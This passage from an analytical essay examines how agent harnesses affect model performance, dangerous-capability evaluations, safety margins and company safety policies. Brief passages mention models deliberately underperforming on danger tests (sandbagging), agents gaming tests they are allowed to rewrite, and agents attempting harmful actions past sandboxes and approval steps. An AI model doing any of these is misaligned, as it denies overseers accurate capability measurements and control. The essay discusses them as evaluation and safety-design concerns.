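Both lifetimes are shorter than the four to sixteen months that the compute-based formula gives for typical techniques. However, the formula estimates when a new model will make up for a whole harness, while each of these lifetimes is for a single part. The lifetimes also depend on Anthropic's release schedule.

The figure for sprints is probably too low, because the earlier harness already had Sonnet 4.5 build one feature at a time and Rajasekaran reused the idea. Measured from the release of Sonnet 4.5, this way of dividing the work lasted 129 days.

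The figure for resets is less certain because Anthropic's staff disagree about which model ended context anxiety. Prabaker and Wilson say in their talk that Opus 4.5 had it and Opus 4.6 did not, which would make the life of the resets 129 days as well. Both written accounts date the change to Opus 4.5 and are more likely to be right, although they may describe the same experiments.

Context anxiety may also have been a quirk of one model. According to Prabaker and Wilson, Sonnet 4.5 tracked its token use better than earlier models did. fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry* reports that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, saw the same rushing when it rebuilt Devin for Sonnet 4.5. The model consistently underestimated how much room it had left, and Cognition's fix involved enabling a million-token context window. Resets also helped with an older problem, the loss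 of coherence in long conversations. But to the extent that resets compensated for a new quirk, the fact that they were needed only briefly is weak evidence of how quickly models gain new abilities.

Anthropic is also unusually well placed to make parts of its own harness unnecessary. Prabaker and Wilson describe a cycle in which developers find a weakness in the model, add a workaround to the harness, train the model to overcome the weakness, and then remove the workaround. Their harness experiments feed into post-training research. Companies that don't train their own models can find weaknesses and build workarounds, but they have to wait for someone else to train the model.

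Anthropic published its description of the resets on 26 November 2025, two days after releasing Opus 4.5. A developer who copied the design for the new model was probably adding resets it didn't need.

### Why the planner and evaluator stayed

Without the planner, Opus 4.6 started building straight away and produced a program with fewer features. The planner helped mainly by setting a more ambitious target, much like the prompt in Fulcrum's experiments that told agents a high score was possible.

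The evaluator's value depended on the task. With Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran's test applications were close to the limit of what the model could build alone, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could reliably build more parts of the applications, and the evaluator was a waste of money on those parts, though it still helped with the harder ones.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the generator builds a feature correctly with probability p, the evaluator catches a fault with probability c, and the generator can fix a fault it learns about with probability f. If the evaluator never rejects correct work, it raises the success rate by

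(1 − p) · c · f

Suppose an evaluator catches 70% of faults. If the generator gets an easy feature right 95% of the time on its first try and fixes 90% of the faults it is shown, the evaluator raises the success rate by about 3 percentage points. For a feature at the edge of the model's ability, with rates of 50% and 60%, the gain is 21 points. For a feature that is far too hard, with both rates at 5%, the gain is again about 3 points, because the generator rarely fixes the faults it is shown. A better model makes some edge features easy and brings some that were far too hard to the edge of its ability, so whether the evaluator's total contribution falls depends on which features people ask for.

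With Opus 4.6, the evaluator tested the music program only after the generator had completed a version. It found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The generator had left these features display-only, and it could fix them once the evaluator pointed them out.

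In early runs, the evaluator identified real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran repeatedly read its logs, found judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. It still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not explored. It also could not tell that the music was poor, because Claude cannot hear.

Some of the benefit may come from the grading criteria alone. In separate experiments on web design, Rajasekaran gave the same four criteria to both the generator and the evaluator. Even before any feedback, the generator's first page was noticeably better than one made without the criteria. Adding the criteria to a prompt takes almost no time, whereas a full design run with 5 to 15 rounds of feedback could take four hours.

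### Removing one part at a time

Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the harness by cutting it back radically and adding several new ideas. The results were worse than before, and with so many changes at once, it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and checked the effect.

Removing one part at a time can mislead a developer when two parts do the same job. For example, if resets and sprints both keep an agent on course, removing either one alone may do no harm, and the developer could wrongly conclude that neither is needed. To rule this out, the developer would have to test all 32 combinations of the five parts. Running each combination once, at $124 to $200 per run, would cost about $4,000 to $6,400, and someone would then have to judge 32 applications. Hu and colleagues could test components more systematically on Qwen and DeepSeek models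 because their benchmark grades programs automatically.

Removing the sprints was not a controlled test either. The model changed at about the same time, evaluation moved from every sprint to the end of the build, and Rajasekaran added new instructions for building AI features. Rajasekaran says Opus 4.5 had needed the sprints, but the only Opus 4.5 run described without them is the solo run, which also had no planner or evaluator. Opus 4.5 might have managed without sprints if it had kept the planner and evaluator.

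### The argument that harnesses move

Rajasekaran concludes that as models improve, different harness designs become useful, but the range of useful designs does not shrink. Developers can remove the parts that a new model makes unnecessary and add others that let it do things that were not possible before.

In *Your harness, your memory* (2026), Harrison Chase of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, rejects the idea that models will absorb more and more of the harness. Chase agrees that a lot of what developers needed in 2023 is no longer necessary, but says other kinds of software have replaced it. Early language-model applications retrieved documents and passed them to the model. Developers then built more complicated fixed workflows, and later today's harnesses.

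As evidence, Chase points to the leaked source code of Claude Code, which had 512,000 lines. But Barbaste and colleagues' study showed that a harness's size is a poor guide to how much it raises scores. Chase also argues that an agent is by definition a model that interacts with tools, so there will always be software around it. This is true, but a hundred-line loop would be enough to meet that definition.

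Chase makes a better point about web search. When OpenAI or Anthropic offers it through an API, a small harness on the company's servers runs the searches, so a customer can delete search code even if the model has absorbed nothing. Chollet and colleagues expect harness improvements in general to work the way web search already does.

Both writers have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Chase's post ends by promoting Deep Agents, LangChain's own harness. Anthropic charges for tokens, so it benefits if customers adopt a harness that uses 20 times as many. It also benefits from reports that its newest model needs less help.

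What developers add for new models is better evidence for their view. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, and Anthropic started adjusting Claude Code for this a few weeks before the model's release in April 2026. Willison compared the instructions for Anthropic's chat product before and after the release. Anthropic had added an instruction to give shorter answers and removed one that discouraged emotes, presumably because the new model no longer overused them.

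New model abilities can also give a harness more to do. Anthropic's hosted agents originally ran in a single container, an isolated computing environment, because earlier models could not keep track of several. Once models could, the single container became a limitation. Anthropic's Managed Agents service now separates the harness from the places where code runs. This also helps to protect credentials and lets Anthropic replace the harness without rebuilding everything else. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 use subagents improved its result by 2.8% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The gain is small, but weaker models might have used subagents badly.

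Some companies rebuild the harness entirely. Cognition reported that its version of Devin for Sonnet 4.5 was more than twice as fast as the old one and 12% better on Cognition's own tests. Because the model and harness changed together, these figures don't isolate the effect of the rebuild.

A team at OpenAI spent five months on a harness for maintaining a large application without any hand-typed code. It included documentation for the agents, automatic checks on the code's structure, and agents that regularly looked for inconsistencies. Böckeler points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code, and that OpenAI wrote little about checking whether the application works correctly. But Böckeler doubts that better models alone will make code maintainable. If Böckeler is right, this kind of harness could outlast many models, because its rules are more about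 the application than about the model's weaknesses.

### Developers who deleted most of their harness

An essay published by the newsletter Latent Space argues the opposite, that models keep taking over the harness's functions and engineers keep deleting the parts no longer needed, until what remains mainly helps people follow the agent's work.

Claude Code's system prompt is an example of such deletion, although the change took time. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) found only minor edits when Sonnet 4.5 came out, with the prompt shrinking from 188 lines to 169. Ten months later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) said the company had removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

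Many of the deleted instructions were usually right. For example, one instruction in the old prompt was to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. Older models wrote bad comments without this rule, but it was wrong for complicated code and for users who wanted documentation. The new prompt instead has an instruction to write code that resembles the code around it. Anthropic also removed examples of tool use because newer models followed them too closely.

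However, the 80% figure overstates how much the models have absorbed. Anthropic moved the instructions for code review and verification, along with the full descriptions of some tools, into separate files that the model loads when it needs them. This material is still part of the harness, even though it is no longer included in every request.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, developers Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar told Willison (2026) that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. This suggests that improvements in the models made the cut possible, and that the old prompt was not simply bad. Published scores for an old and a new model, each tested with both prompts, would settle the question. Wu also said the team is not completely confident that its tests catch every effect of a prompt change, so a small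 loss could have gone undetected despite the report of "no measurable loss".

The team also removed Claude Code's dedicated search tools and let the model search from the command line. It kept the file-editing tool, mainly so the product can show users each proposed change and ask for approval. Wu thinks users who don't require these approvals could manage without the tool. This fits Latent Space's prediction that the parts of the harness that remain will serve people.

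In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says that leaner system prompts for GPT-5.6 raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests and reduced costs by 33–67%. This suggests that the removed instructions, which were part of the harness, had begun to lower the model's scores.

Companies that buy their models from others have made similar cuts. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) describes an agent at Vercel, a web-hosting company, that answers employees' questions about company data. Vercel replaced 18 specialised tools with a single command-line tool for Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the agent ran 3.5 times as fast with 37% fewer tokens. Vercel uses the story to promote its own software for building agents. The higher success rate also means little without knowing how many questions were tested,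 since on a set of five it would be one more correct answer. One tool was enough partly because Vercel already had files defining its business terms and data. Those files are part of the agent's environment, not its harness, but a company without them might have had to keep more of the tools.

Browser Use, a company that makes agents for operating websites, threw away its first harness because the existing code made every new feature hard to add. It said such harnesses fail because they leave out actions the model needs, and it mentioned only in passing that models had become much better. By that account, the old harness might have been a mistake even for the old models. Zunic's *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* describes a second round of deletion, in which the company removed thousands of lines of code for finding, clicking and typing into parts of a web page. It replaced them with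 a short guide and some Python helpers, and the model writes any function that is missing.

*Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, reports leading results on two web benchmarks with a similar approach. Its harness has about 1,000 lines of code and gives the model a terminal where it can write programs to control a browser. The results support Browser Use's claim that simple harnesses work well on websites, but they do not show whether such harnesses would have worked with older models.

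An old harness can also hide a new model's improvement. Alation's *Delete All the Code* describes replacing a group of cooperating agents that wrote database queries with a simpler design for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. Before the rewrite, the company tried better models in the old harness and saw no improvement. If those models do better in a simple loop, as Alation says, the gain from the old harness shrinks with every upgrade and eventually becomes negative. A developer who tests new models only in the old harness might conclude that the models had stopped improving. Alation sells the new agent, so it has a reason to describe the old one unfavourably.

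As with leaderboard entries, failures are less likely to reach the public, and Rajasekaran's first attempt at simplification is a rare exception.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because only one of them kept the work the same. Vercel's agent answered the same kind of question before and after the change, and Claude Code's developers ran their existing coding tests with a shorter prompt. A better model often needs less harness for fixed work like this. Rajasekaran deliberately chose work near the limit of each model's ability, where there are always failures for an evaluator to catch. A company whose workload stays the same can therefore expect to delete parts of its harness over time, while one that asks for more with every new model will probably keep adding them.

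### Tuning that does not carry over

Changing models can also make a carefully tuned harness less effective. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that many improvements to prompts, tools and control loops failed to transfer between models. With newer models, these changes often helped less, made no difference or lowered performance. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since the changes are tuned to one model's behavior and the next model behaves differently.

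It gives no figures for this decline, but its comparisons between model families show how model-specific the tuning can be. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls stopped them from reasoning for too long without checking anything. Gemini and Grok often took the number literally and made empty calls to reach it. GPT models edited files best in a particular patch format, while Grok 4.20 made fewer mistakes when separate tools handled viewing and editing. These preferences come from training, so they could also change between generations of the same family. In *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, Chase advises developers who build their own harness to keep basic parts such as file editing close to what the model saw in training.

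The group expects other parts of the harness to survive model changes. If a model requests a replacement for text that appears several times in a file, the harness should require it to specify which occurrence to change instead of changing them all. After each edit, the harness should show the model which lines changed. A better model may make more precise requests and need to clarify them less often, but it will still need to see what the harness did.

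The group built its own open-source harness, Simple Strands Agent, around these ideas, so it benefits if they last. Even this harness uses slightly different prompts and tools for Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok.

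## Testing for dangerous capabilities with a fixed harness

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide on safeguards and releases. Running every model in the same harness makes the scores comparable, but it is a poor way to measure what a model could do in a better harness. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to test with good harnesses, but neither they nor Anthropic clearly commits to retesting an old model when an outsider builds a better harness for it.

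### Comparing models and bounding them

One of the two purposes of such a test is to compare models, for example to see whether a new model is better at hacking than the last one. A fixed harness suits this purpose because differences in score then come from the models, but the comparison holds only for that harness. When the GAIA harness changed on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a random pair of models kept the same order in only about 58% of cases.

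The other job is to put an upper bound on what a model could do for somebody who tries hard. Write Hₜ for the set of harnesses that people have built by time t. The tester wants to know the model's score in the best of them:

Uₜ(m) = max S(m, h), over all h in Hₜ

A test in one of these harnesses gives a single S(m, h), which can equal but not exceed this maximum. Hₜ also grows as people build more harnesses, so Uₜ(m) can rise, up to some unknown limit, while the model's weights stay the same.

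A model that fails to break into a hardened system has therefore shown only that it can't do so in the harness tested, while a success in any harness shows that it can. The choice of harness thus matters most when a developer wants to conclude that a model is safe. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one form of that capability as a "tool-augmented model" finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, so OpenAI has to test the model with good tools to rule it out.

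### Old harnesses and late ones

A harness written for earlier models can limit a new model's performance. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the score on CORE-Bench Hard rose by 15.6 points in Claude Code but by only 4.4 points, or two of the 45 tasks, in the leaderboard's own harness, CORE-Agent. A tester who had only CORE-Agent would have seen almost no progress between the two models. This error is particularly bad in a test for dangerous capabilities, because it can hide a jump in ability while the developer is deciding whether to release the model.

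A better harness can also appear after the test. OpenHands reached its best-of-five score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet about two months after the model's release, without Anthropic retraining the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that agents that rewrite their own tools especially need watching, because the harness can then improve without anyone deciding to improve it. They also warn that an agent with permission to rewrite its own tests may game them, so a rising score in such a harness needs checking.

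### How a minimal harness distorts the trend

A minimal harness understates what a model can do, but it can exaggerate how fast models are improving. Two Claude models' public scores on SWE-bench Verified show how.

| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Rise, points | Rise, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.80 | 64.93 | 12.13 | 0.50 |
| OpenHands, as published | 66.40 | 70.40 | 4.00 | 0.19 |
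| OpenHands, one attempt for the older model | 60.60 | 70.40 | 9.80 | 0.44 |

In mini-SWE-agent, the newer model appears to have improved three times as much as in OpenHands. Part of the 12.13-point rise was ability that people could already get from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running it in OpenHands. In the notation used earlier for harness gains,

[S(m′, h₀) − S(m, h₀)] − [S(m′, h) − S(m, h)] = G(m) − G(m′)

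The left side is how much more the score rises in the minimal harness, and the right side is how much the harness gain falls. Both are 8.13 points for the published scores. So a minimal harness overstates the trend by as many points as the gain shrinks. If the gain grows, as it did between the two models on CORE-Bench Hard, the simpler harness understates the trend.

The 8.13-point distortion is probably an overestimate, because the old OpenHands score comes from five attempts per task. With one attempt per task for both models, the OpenHands score would rise by 9.80 points and the distortion would be only 2.33 points, which could easily be due to chance. The identity holds whatever the numbers are, but the results from these two models are weak evidence that the distortion is large.

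Forecasts depend on which scores are used. Suppose a forecaster extends a straight line through each pair of scores to predict when a Sonnet model will reach 80%. The line through the mini-SWE-agent scores gets there after 1.2 more releases, the line through the published OpenHands scores after 2.4, and the line through the one-attempt scores after 1.0. The first two lines cross after two-thirds of a release, which would imply that later models score lower with OpenHands than with mini-SWE-agent. That could happen, but a forecaster should not assume it without meaning to.

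When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, its score matters more than how fast scores are rising. Suppose 60% on this benchmark marked a danger threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had crossed it in OpenHands by April 2025, narrowly with one attempt and clearly with five. A tester who used only mini-SWE-agent would conclude that Claude 4 Sonnet was the first to cross it, in May. Safeguards based on the mini-SWE-agent score would have come one model too late, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have remained in use without them.

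### How large the elicitation gap has been

The best-known estimate of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test measures and what better elicitation would show, comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) and is now mostly of historical interest. The paper tested 17 models in a simple harness with two command shells and a file editor, limiting each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this harness, while the best public harness known to use the same model reached 62.2%, a gap of 29 percentage points, or 1.2 logits. Some of the gap came from tuning to the benchmark, since the strongest harnesses often used more compute and had separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again.

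Pimpale and colleagues then forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. They used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified using only runs in their simple harness, and 87% when they added the best public results.

Models in simple harnesses did far better than the low forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent, 24 points above the low forecast, and 78.2% in SWE-agent, 9 points below the high one. The comparison is rough, because those runs allowed 300 turns and SWE-agent may not have been the best harness available. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their method did not account for recent advances in using more compute per answer. Still, they forecast a gap of 33 points between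 simple and elaborate harnesses, and the gap for this model was 0.4 points. A forecast fitted before models absorb a harness misses the catch-up, while one fitted during it, like the line through the two Sonnet models, may project it too far.

On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues attribute this to how little effort had gone into improving Cybench scores. If they are right, a small elicitation gap on a dangerous task can mean that nobody has tried very hard to elicit better performance.

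A more recent audit looks similar but measures something different. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers (4,766 in an earlier version) that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For each paper with enough data, it used Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare the tested models with the best public model at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart. The gap is growing by about 4 points a year.

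This gap is between two models, so it doesn't measure how much a better harness would have added to the model the researchers tested. Its size also depends heavily on the test dates. Only 746 of the scored papers give those dates, and their median gap is 3.52 points. For the others, the date is an estimate, which may inflate the gap. Researchers who report their dates may also be more careful about testing recent models, so the smaller figure may not represent the whole literature.

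The audit found that, among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts state whether reasoning was on or off. Yet about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone who relies on such a paper for a risk assessment often can't tell whether the model or the setup caused a failure.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small handicaps compound. If nine settings each let a model show 95% of its ability, and the effects multiply, the model shows only 63% of its ability in the test. With example values for each setting, they get 12%, which is an illustration rather than a measurement. The value for the harness, 53%, comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it includes an improvement in the model. They also acknowledge that the settings interact and can partly compensate for one another.

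### Safety margins

METR recommends a safety margin between the score that triggers action and the danger threshold. The margin should cover any improvements the developer makes to the model before the next round of tests, as well as any made by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights.

We can estimate the size of a margin in effective compute. Suppose the tester's harness falls short of today's best one by a factor u, the best harness becomes h times as valuable each year, and the next test is t years away. If the weights stay fixed, the margin has to be at least

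u · hᵗ

With u = 5, h = 3 and half a year between tests, the margin has to be a factor of 8.7. If the tester uses the best harness, so that u = 1, a factor of 1.7 is enough. On these assumptions, most of the margin makes up for a poor harness at the time of the test, and better elicitation would make that part unnecessary.

Anthropic's original policy had a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer. Davidson and colleagues estimated in their survey that a typical technique was worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so the buffer would have covered one technique at the low end of that range but not one at the high end. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large it should be. Anthropic replaced it with a requirement to match the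 efforts of likely adversaries and make informal estimates of future progress.

Better forecasts could support a number again. In a write-up for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, Eli and Joel extended Davidson and colleagues' survey to ask how fast the gains from harnesses, fine-tuning and other techniques grow over time. They estimated some very rough growth rates, but mainly concluded that the data were insufficient and that somebody needed to run experiments.

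They were especially unsure how well techniques combine. Two techniques that are each worth 5 times the compute could be worth 25 times together if they fix different weaknesses, or still about 5 times if they fix the same one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a new model would take 17 months to match the 25-fold gain and 8 months to match the 5-fold gain. Eli and Joel also want to measure gains directly on tasks related to dangerous abilities, since an average over ordinary benchmarks may not apply to those tasks.

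### Is there a large hidden reserve?

How much margin a developer needs depends on whether today's models have a lot of ability that nobody has yet drawn out. People who think they do point to GPT-3. Most of what it could do was unknown when OpenAI released it, and adding one sentence to the prompt later nearly quadrupled a GPT-3 model's score on school maths problems. AI companies also put far more work into building the next model than into exploring the last one. On this view, the fact that nobody can name a specific improvement today is only weak evidence that none remain, because nobody could have named the earlier ones in advance either.

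The main reply is that reinforcement learning before release now captures much of the gain from better prompts and harnesses. A model that has practised millions of coding tasks has probably found most of the tricks that a better prompt would teach it. METR found no clear benefit from Claude Code or Codex on its long software tasks, which fits this view. Many elicitation methods also work on only one task and need an expert to devise them, so the higher score partly reflects the expert's skill. When current models fail at hard debugging, they often seem not to understand the program, and a harness can do little to fix that.

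On software repair, the evidence favours the sceptics for recent models but not for older ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% in its best public harness. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower than that, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored less than 3 points higher. The better harness therefore improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by almost as much as two model releases did. SWE-agent added less than half a point to Claude Opus 4.5's score.

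Models can still have untapped capability on tasks they haven't been heavily trained on. Fulcrum doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score on a task that models had probably never practised, although this took more tokens. On GAIA, harnesses with different tools raised some recent scores by over 20 points, and Starace concludes that the elicitation gap isn't guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

One proposed shortcut is to assume that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on hard-to-grade work as it does on the tasks it was trained on. This gives a rough upper limit on the model's capability without building a better harness. But the tester must decide which training task is as hard as, say, planning a laboratory procedure, and there is no agreed way to do that.

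Some dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws, are close to the coding work that developers train models on hardest. Others, such as planning the production of a pathogen, are further from that work, and companies have good reasons to avoid training for them. A biology test may therefore need a larger margin for elicitation than a hacking test, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

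The sceptics also assume that the model is trying to do well. A model might deliberately do badly on a danger test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework has testers either find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit. Elicitation could also gradually become less effective as models grow more complex, without any deception that a tester could catch.

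Anthropic's past tests show that under-elicitation doesn't always change a decision. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, said the tests had significantly under-elicited the models. The commenter thought the models were still far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push them over. That argument gets weaker as models approach the thresholds.

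### What current policies require

OpenAI has the most explicit rule on harnesses. The company aims to measure everything that a determined adversary could extract from the model. Its testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also include fine-tuning. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. The policy dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still described it as the foundation of the company's approach.

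Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses less demanding wording. The company says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding", computing power and other additions, so that it tests the systems people are likely to build with the model. It acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its own testers do. The exception is AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google does. There it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own researchers, without having to choose a test harness.

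Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to consider the harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker, and to test versions of the model without safety training. They also had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next full test. The 2026 policy has no specific rule on elicitation. Instead, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evidence.

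In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include harnesses and tools. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

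These documents differ more on when to test again. OpenAI's policy covers any new agentic system, including one for internal use, that substantially extends what AI can do. It also covers significant new features for an existing model if they make the earlier report out of date. A powerful new harness from OpenAI could therefore trigger testing without a new model. For harnesses built by others, OpenAI promises only to monitor elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed".

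Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. Later versions need another one if their performance has risen enough to undermine the earlier case for safety, and the company checks for such a rise after each round of post-training. A new harness around unchanged weights doesn't start this process. Google DeepMind monitors its products after release, though, and may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress reduces the safety buffer. Under its first policy, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

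Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to setting a schedule for retesting models as harnesses improve. It required a full test once a model had gained fourfold in effective compute, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. A footnote included better agent harnesses among these improvements. Anthropic measured the improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. The two conditions are hard to reconcile with Davidson and colleagues' figures, since a single technique worth 5 times the compute would exceed the fourfold gain that required a test at once.

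The 2026 policy drops the six-month rule. Anthropic now publishes a risk report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic can use the regular reports to consider how new harnesses affect old models, but the policy doesn't require it to rerun the old tests.

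The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats model evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life. Elicitation has to be state of the art and match expected use, so a harness that many people adopt after release should raise the standard for the next test. However, the code's safety chapter applies to model providers and not to AI systems, so a startup that only builds a harness around another company's model has no duties under it.

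METR's framework document (2025) includes trigger points during development and deployment, some for full evaluations and some for lighter ones. A lighter evaluation would suit a new harness, because most new harnesses will change very little.

### Two harnesses at every release

Developers could fix much of this by testing each new model in both a minimal harness that stays the same from year to year and the best harness available. They would also test the previous model in the new best harness and publish all the scores. Each release would need three new sets of runs, since the previous model already has a score in the minimal harness.

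The minimal harness gives a consistent comparison between models, and the best harness gives a higher and more realistic lower bound on what the new model can do. Running the old model again shows how much of the apparent progress came from the harness and provides the four scores needed to calculate shrinkage. It also tests directly for a hidden reserve. If last year's model in this year's harness performs like this year's model, the reserve was large. If the old model crosses a danger threshold, the developer has to protect a product that people are already using.

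"Best available" needs a definition, or a developer could pick a convenient one. A reasonable minimum is to try the developer's own product, the strongest public harness for that kind of task, and a harness that a strong model has written for the purpose. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the last can cost under $40. The tester should tune all three on separate practice tasks and report the harness version, token budget, time limit and number of attempts with each score. For the upper bound, the share of tasks the model solves at least once in several attempts is more useful than the average success rate, since an attacker can often try again.

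Between releases, a developer could run each promising new harness on a cheap, harmless benchmark and repeat the dangerous-capability tests only if the score rose by more than the safety margin allows. This screening could miss a harness that improves only dangerous capabilities, so hacking and biology would need their own benchmarks.

The fixed-model experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose would show whether this testing is worth doing. Its harnesses range from one with no tools to one in which the model writes tools and keeps them for later rounds. If the model can solve no more tasks with the last harness than with the first, these harnesses don't extend what it can do, and a developer who tests only when the weights change misses nothing by ignoring them.

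Computing costs are modest for automated tests. If runs cost as much as Claude Opus 4.5's did on CORE-Bench Hard, the three new sets, repeated three times each, would cost roughly $800 to $1,500 per benchmark. Tests with very long tasks would cost much more.

Skilled labour is probably the larger expense. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for just two of the models in its original time-horizon study. Frequent testing can also lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter one had forced its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

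Some tests are too expensive to run in every harness. OpenAI separates automated evaluations from "deep dives", which can include expert testers and work in biology laboratories. A developer could run the automated tests in both harnesses and repeat a deep dive only when the automated results change a lot.

A small test set, such as one with 50 tasks, can show that a model has crossed a threshold by a wide margin, but it can hardly measure how much the gain from a harness has shrunk.

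Publishing the harness is also risky, because a harness that makes a model much better at hacking is itself a hacking tool. Developers can publish the scores and a general description while sharing the harness only with trusted testers. Outsiders then can't reproduce the result, so an independent tester should have access to both the harness and the old model. This requires developers to keep the weights of retired models.

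A company that serves a model from its own computers can respond to a bad test result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, and can only warn people about what later tests find. It therefore needs to test an open-weight model with its best harness, and apply its largest safety margin, before release.

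## Safety measures built into the harness

Many of the safeguards companies put around a model are part of the harness: instructions, confirmation steps, permissions, sandboxes and filters. Better models make some of these safeguards unnecessary and weaken others. Anyone who simplifies a harness for a new model has to work out which parts prevent harm and what those parts depend on. Ordinary task benchmarks don't measure either of these things.

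### What a better model does to each measure

Some safety measures make up for a weakness in the model. For example, an agent's instructions might tell it to ask before deleting files because an older model sometimes deleted the wrong ones. A model that can tell which files the user still needs has less need for that instruction, much as Claude Opus 4.5 did not need context resets.

Other measures work only while the model lacks some ability. A company might let an agent search a large archive because it assumes the agent can't piece together a trade secret from scattered documents. That assumption becomes less safe with each new model, even if nobody changes the archive or the harness.

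Outside limits depend least on the model's ability, because something the model doesn't control enforces them. Examples are a computer with no network connection, a password stored on another machine, and a payment system that sends money only after a person approves. These limits can still fail because of a wrong setting, a software flaw or an inattentive approver.

A rough formula shows why the difference matters. If a is the chance that the model attempts something it shouldn't during a task, and b is the chance that the attempt succeeds, the risk per task is

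a · b

An instruction to be careful lowers the chance that a model attempts a harmful action, and a barrier lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a new model reduces the chance of an attempt from 1% to 0.2%, but raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 50%. The risk, which is the product of the two, doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%. If a barrier stops 999 in 1,000 attempts by either model, switching to the new model instead reduces the risk by four-fifths.

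| Measure | What it depends on | Likely effect of a better model | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask before deleting | The model following it | Less need for it | Accidents with and without the instruction |
| Wide access to harmless-looking data | The model failing to combine the data | Weaker protection | What a strong model can work out from the data |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | A barrier without flaws | Little, unless the model can find a flaw | The barrier and its settings |
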